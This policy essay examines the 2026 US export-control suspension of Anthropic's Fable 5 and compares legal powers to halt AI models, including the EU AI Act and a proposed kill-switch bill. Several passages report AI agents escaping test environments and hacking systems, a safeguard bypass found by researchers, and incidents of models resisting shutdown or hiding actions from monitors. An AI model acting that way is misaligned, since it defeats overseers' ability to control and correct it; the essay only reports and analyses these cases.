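Congress has not passed a law specifically allowing the government to withdraw a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security.

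| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
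| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic three days after the launch. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for all customers because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

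The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

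Two weeks later, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

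### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that no model resists every attempt to get around its safeguards, so recalling models over one narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

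Anthropic's later tests supported part of this argument. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic also says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, and strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. But the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the weakness justified the order.

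The halt also harmed security because it cut off Mythos 5, which was already restricted to partners who used it to defend their systems.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". To get its models back into use, it promised the government earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

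### A licensing system without published rules

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Transformer, which thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic who supported neither the order nor its secrecy complained that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved.

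The order also conflicted with a system the administration had only just begun to build. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which were powerful enough to be covered.

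The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department acted before the testing process could have started, although the order gave the department only a consultative role in that process.

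OpenAI then accepted a limit without a formal order. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly have regarded the request as voluntary two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models.

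GPT-5.6 was released narrowly at first and then more widely, as in a staged release, but nobody published what evidence would allow the expansion. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them.

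Publishing the framework might make it fairer without making it useful for slow harms. The executive order's test covers only cyber abilities, and 30 days is far too short to reveal harms that take years to appear.

### Why the halt took only hours

A government can make the action lag very short, as the Fable 5 case shows. Anthropic hosted the model on computers it controlled, and the department did not have to hold a hearing or prove its case in court first. The suspected danger was also immediate, so waiting even a week could have mattered.

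Stopping Fable 5 also caused unusually little disruption, because customers had been using it for only three days and could go back to an older model. Some still had trouble. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for software that automatically switched to the newest model, since that software might stop working or still be sending requests to a restricted model. If Fable 5 had been available for three years, customers would probably have depended on it far more, as some did on GPT-4o.

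A slow harm would also be harder to fix during a short suspension. Anthropic could add a filter against a particular technique within weeks, but it could not restore a skill that users had lost through years without practice. Export controls are also a poor legal tool for slow harms, because they restrict foreigners' access to technology and do not give officials a reason to withdraw a chatbot that harms Americans.

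### What the EU can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawing a product stops it from reaching new customers, while recalling it takes it back from those who already have it. The Commission could therefore first ask a provider to close a model to new users and let existing users keep it while researchers study a suspected slow harm.

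The Commission has several steps available before it reaches that point:

- **Documents.** Article 91 lets it demand information about the model and its testing.
- **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts. A scientific panel can prompt this with a formal alert.
- **Dialogue.** The Commission may discuss remedies with the provider and make any promises it accepts legally binding.
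- **Measures.** Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article says only that the measure must be necessary and appropriate.

The European Commission normally gives a provider at least ten working days to respond before acting under the EU AI Act, though it can move sooner in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a court suspends it. Since the Act sets no overall deadline, an ordinary case could take months.

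A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million, which could be less than it earned from the model in a year. The European Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

Slow harm can in principle count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The definition includes foreseeable negative effects on public health and on society as a whole, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Widespread emotional dependence on a frontier chatbot might meet that condition, while the same dependence on a companion app running a small, older model probably would not.

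The Commission's first major cases look likely to concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed such incidents, as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act might not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The incidents were sudden and the companies reported them, so the investigations would reveal little about how the Commission would handle a harm that appeared only in long studies of users.

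### Italy's use of privacy law

Italy's data protection authority has used privacy law to block chatbots quickly. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

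An earlier Italian order, against the companion app Replika in February 2023, came closer to addressing a slow harm. The authority worried that an app designed to influence people's moods could put children and emotionally fragile people at greater risk. It could act without waiting for a study showing that users became dependent, but it had to base the order on a breach of data protection rules, particularly the use of children's data without a valid legal basis.

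Privacy law lets a data protection authority block a chatbot quickly, but it addresses long-term harm only indirectly. A company can get its chatbot back online by correcting the age checks and privacy notices, without showing that long-term users are unharmed. If a chatbot complied with the rules on personal data, the authority might have no ground for blocking it even if it made adults lonelier.

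### A proposed kill switch

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which would give the US government direct power to halt a model. The bill would require large companies to be able to shut down their most expensive models. If the Secretary of Homeland Security found that a "covered incident" had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown.

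Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing goals that its developer and operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count. Fable 5's reported weakness would probably have met none of these conditions, so the bill would not have authorised the June shutdown.

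The bill would involve more procedure than the export-control order did. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, though asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Refusing to comply could cost $20 million a day. The department would have to report each order to Congress. When writing the rules, it would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

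A slow harm could easily reach the bill's damage threshold. If a chatbot cost a million people $100 each in lost earnings, the total would be $100 million. Unlike New York's definition of catastrophic risk, the bill does not explicitly require the damage to come from a single incident. But the government would have to trace the losses to conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and a chatbot that wrote essays whenever pupils asked would be working as intended. The government could also use the power only after an incident, whereas a test of unreasonable risk could allow it to act before the damage was complete.

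### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Burden of proof | Speed | Appeal | Does slow harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A security threat from foreign access | Officials decide, without having to publish evidence | Hours | Limited court review | No |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | The Commission must justify the measure | Probably months, faster if urgent | EU courts | Yes, if tied to the most advanced models' capabilities |
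| Italian privacy order | Unlawful use of personal data | The authority identifies a breach, and the company must show that it complies | Days | Italian courts | Only if a privacy rule is also broken |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident | Homeland Security must find that one occurred | As soon as practicable after the order | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | Rarely |

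The powers governments can use fastest are the least suited to harms that take years to appear. An official can issue an export-control order based on a suspicion because the law gives national security great weight, and the Italian authority can act quickly because a missing age check is easy to establish. The EU's power comes closest to covering slow harms, but the Commission would need evidence to use it, and monitoring may never produce that evidence.

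### The case for a halting power in law

People who distrust both companies and the current administration can still support a halting power. Companies bear only part of the damage their models do, and their voluntary commitments to pause are weak or conditional. The Fable 5 case shows that a government without a dedicated law may use whatever other power it can find. A statute could at least specify what evidence officials need to issue an order, how quickly they must explain it and when it ends.

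The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to override the order. It thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a president having such power without rules. The Brennan Center says only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and license advanced models.

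Some of the technical groundwork for a mandatory system may already exist. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the executive order's classified benchmark is what a workable mandatory system would need, even though the order rules out such a system. The argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for slow harms, because testers can measure within days how well a model finds software flaws. A regulator for slow harms would instead need to compare users with non-users.

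### Political abuse

A government that can halt AI products can use that power to reward friends and punish opponents. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic when the Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the order. The government's security concern may have been sincere, but secrecy makes it impossible to tell.

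The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model while approving one from a company the president's family had invested in. The Kill Switch Act would not remove this danger, because a member of the president's cabinet would issue the orders. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls this cabinet control the catch in the bill.

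The power to halt a model over slow harms may be especially open to abuse, because the evidence is uncertain and almost any popular product could be accused of making people lonelier or less skilled. Requiring a published study before a halt would make it harder for officials to invent a reason. An independent regulator whose leaders serve fixed terms would also help, though presidents can put pressure on independent agencies too.

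### Limits on prior approval

A US halting law would face at least two legal obstacles. One is that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a law that clearly grants the authority.

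Another obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which makes it very hard for the US government to require permission before publication. A similar dispute arose over software in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could settle the question.

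It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. These could resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must carry the burden of proof, may hold up a film only briefly, and must allow a prompt decision by a court. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

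These limits matter most for open weights, because publishing them resembles publishing code. Hosted models are probably easier to regulate, since the government can treat them as a service, but companies may argue that a chatbot's answers are speech too. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that Character.AI's output was protected speech. Higher courts have not settled the issue.

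Prompt court review works better for orders about urgent dangers than for those about slow harms. A judge can decide within weeks whether a security flaw is serious, but the best study of users' dependence on a model may not finish for years. If the law allowed only a brief halt, the government would often have to let deployment resume before the results arrived.

### Regulatory capture

Large AI companies may shape governments' power to halt models in ways that protect them from competitors. A company with thousands of staff can afford long reviews and legal challenges that would ruin a start-up. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of its own regulation.

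Just Security argues that the current system could let the companies that help write the rules keep the most capable models among themselves and their partners for a long time. The executive order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. It doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access or specify how long that access lasts before the public gets it.

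Critics of regulation can also influence it. The Brennan Center cites media reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to delay the executive order. He dropped his opposition after the government shortened the review period from 90 days to 30.

Regulatory capture may weaken protection against slow harms more than it burdens start-ups. A regulator close to the largest companies might never use its power against a profitable chatbot, and slow harms would create no emergency that forced it to decide. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the technology, which helps start-ups but does not reduce the largest companies' influence over the regulator.

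### A power that fits slow harms

A law could set one procedure for sudden dangers and another for slow ones. When a harm takes years to build up, little of it occurs during a 90-day hearing, so the government can let the company respond and have a court examine the evidence before an order takes effect. The regulator could stop the company from adding users during the hearing.

How an order ends should also depend on the type of harm. A 30-day order suits a security flaw, because engineers may fix it in that time. But 30 days would add little evidence about a suspected loss of skills. In that case, a limit on new users could last until researchers report the results of a named study, with a court checking every year that the study is still under way and the limit still justified.

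The standard for halting a model would need to cover gradual harm to many people as well as disasters. Congress could set the standard at "unreasonable risk" and define that to include effects that accumulate across users and successive models. Judges might still demand strong proof, as they did with formaldehyde and asbestos. The law would therefore also have to make developers pay for independent long-term studies and keep comparison groups, starting before most people have access. Without these, regulators could lack the evidence they need to stop a harmful product, even if they have the legal power to do so.
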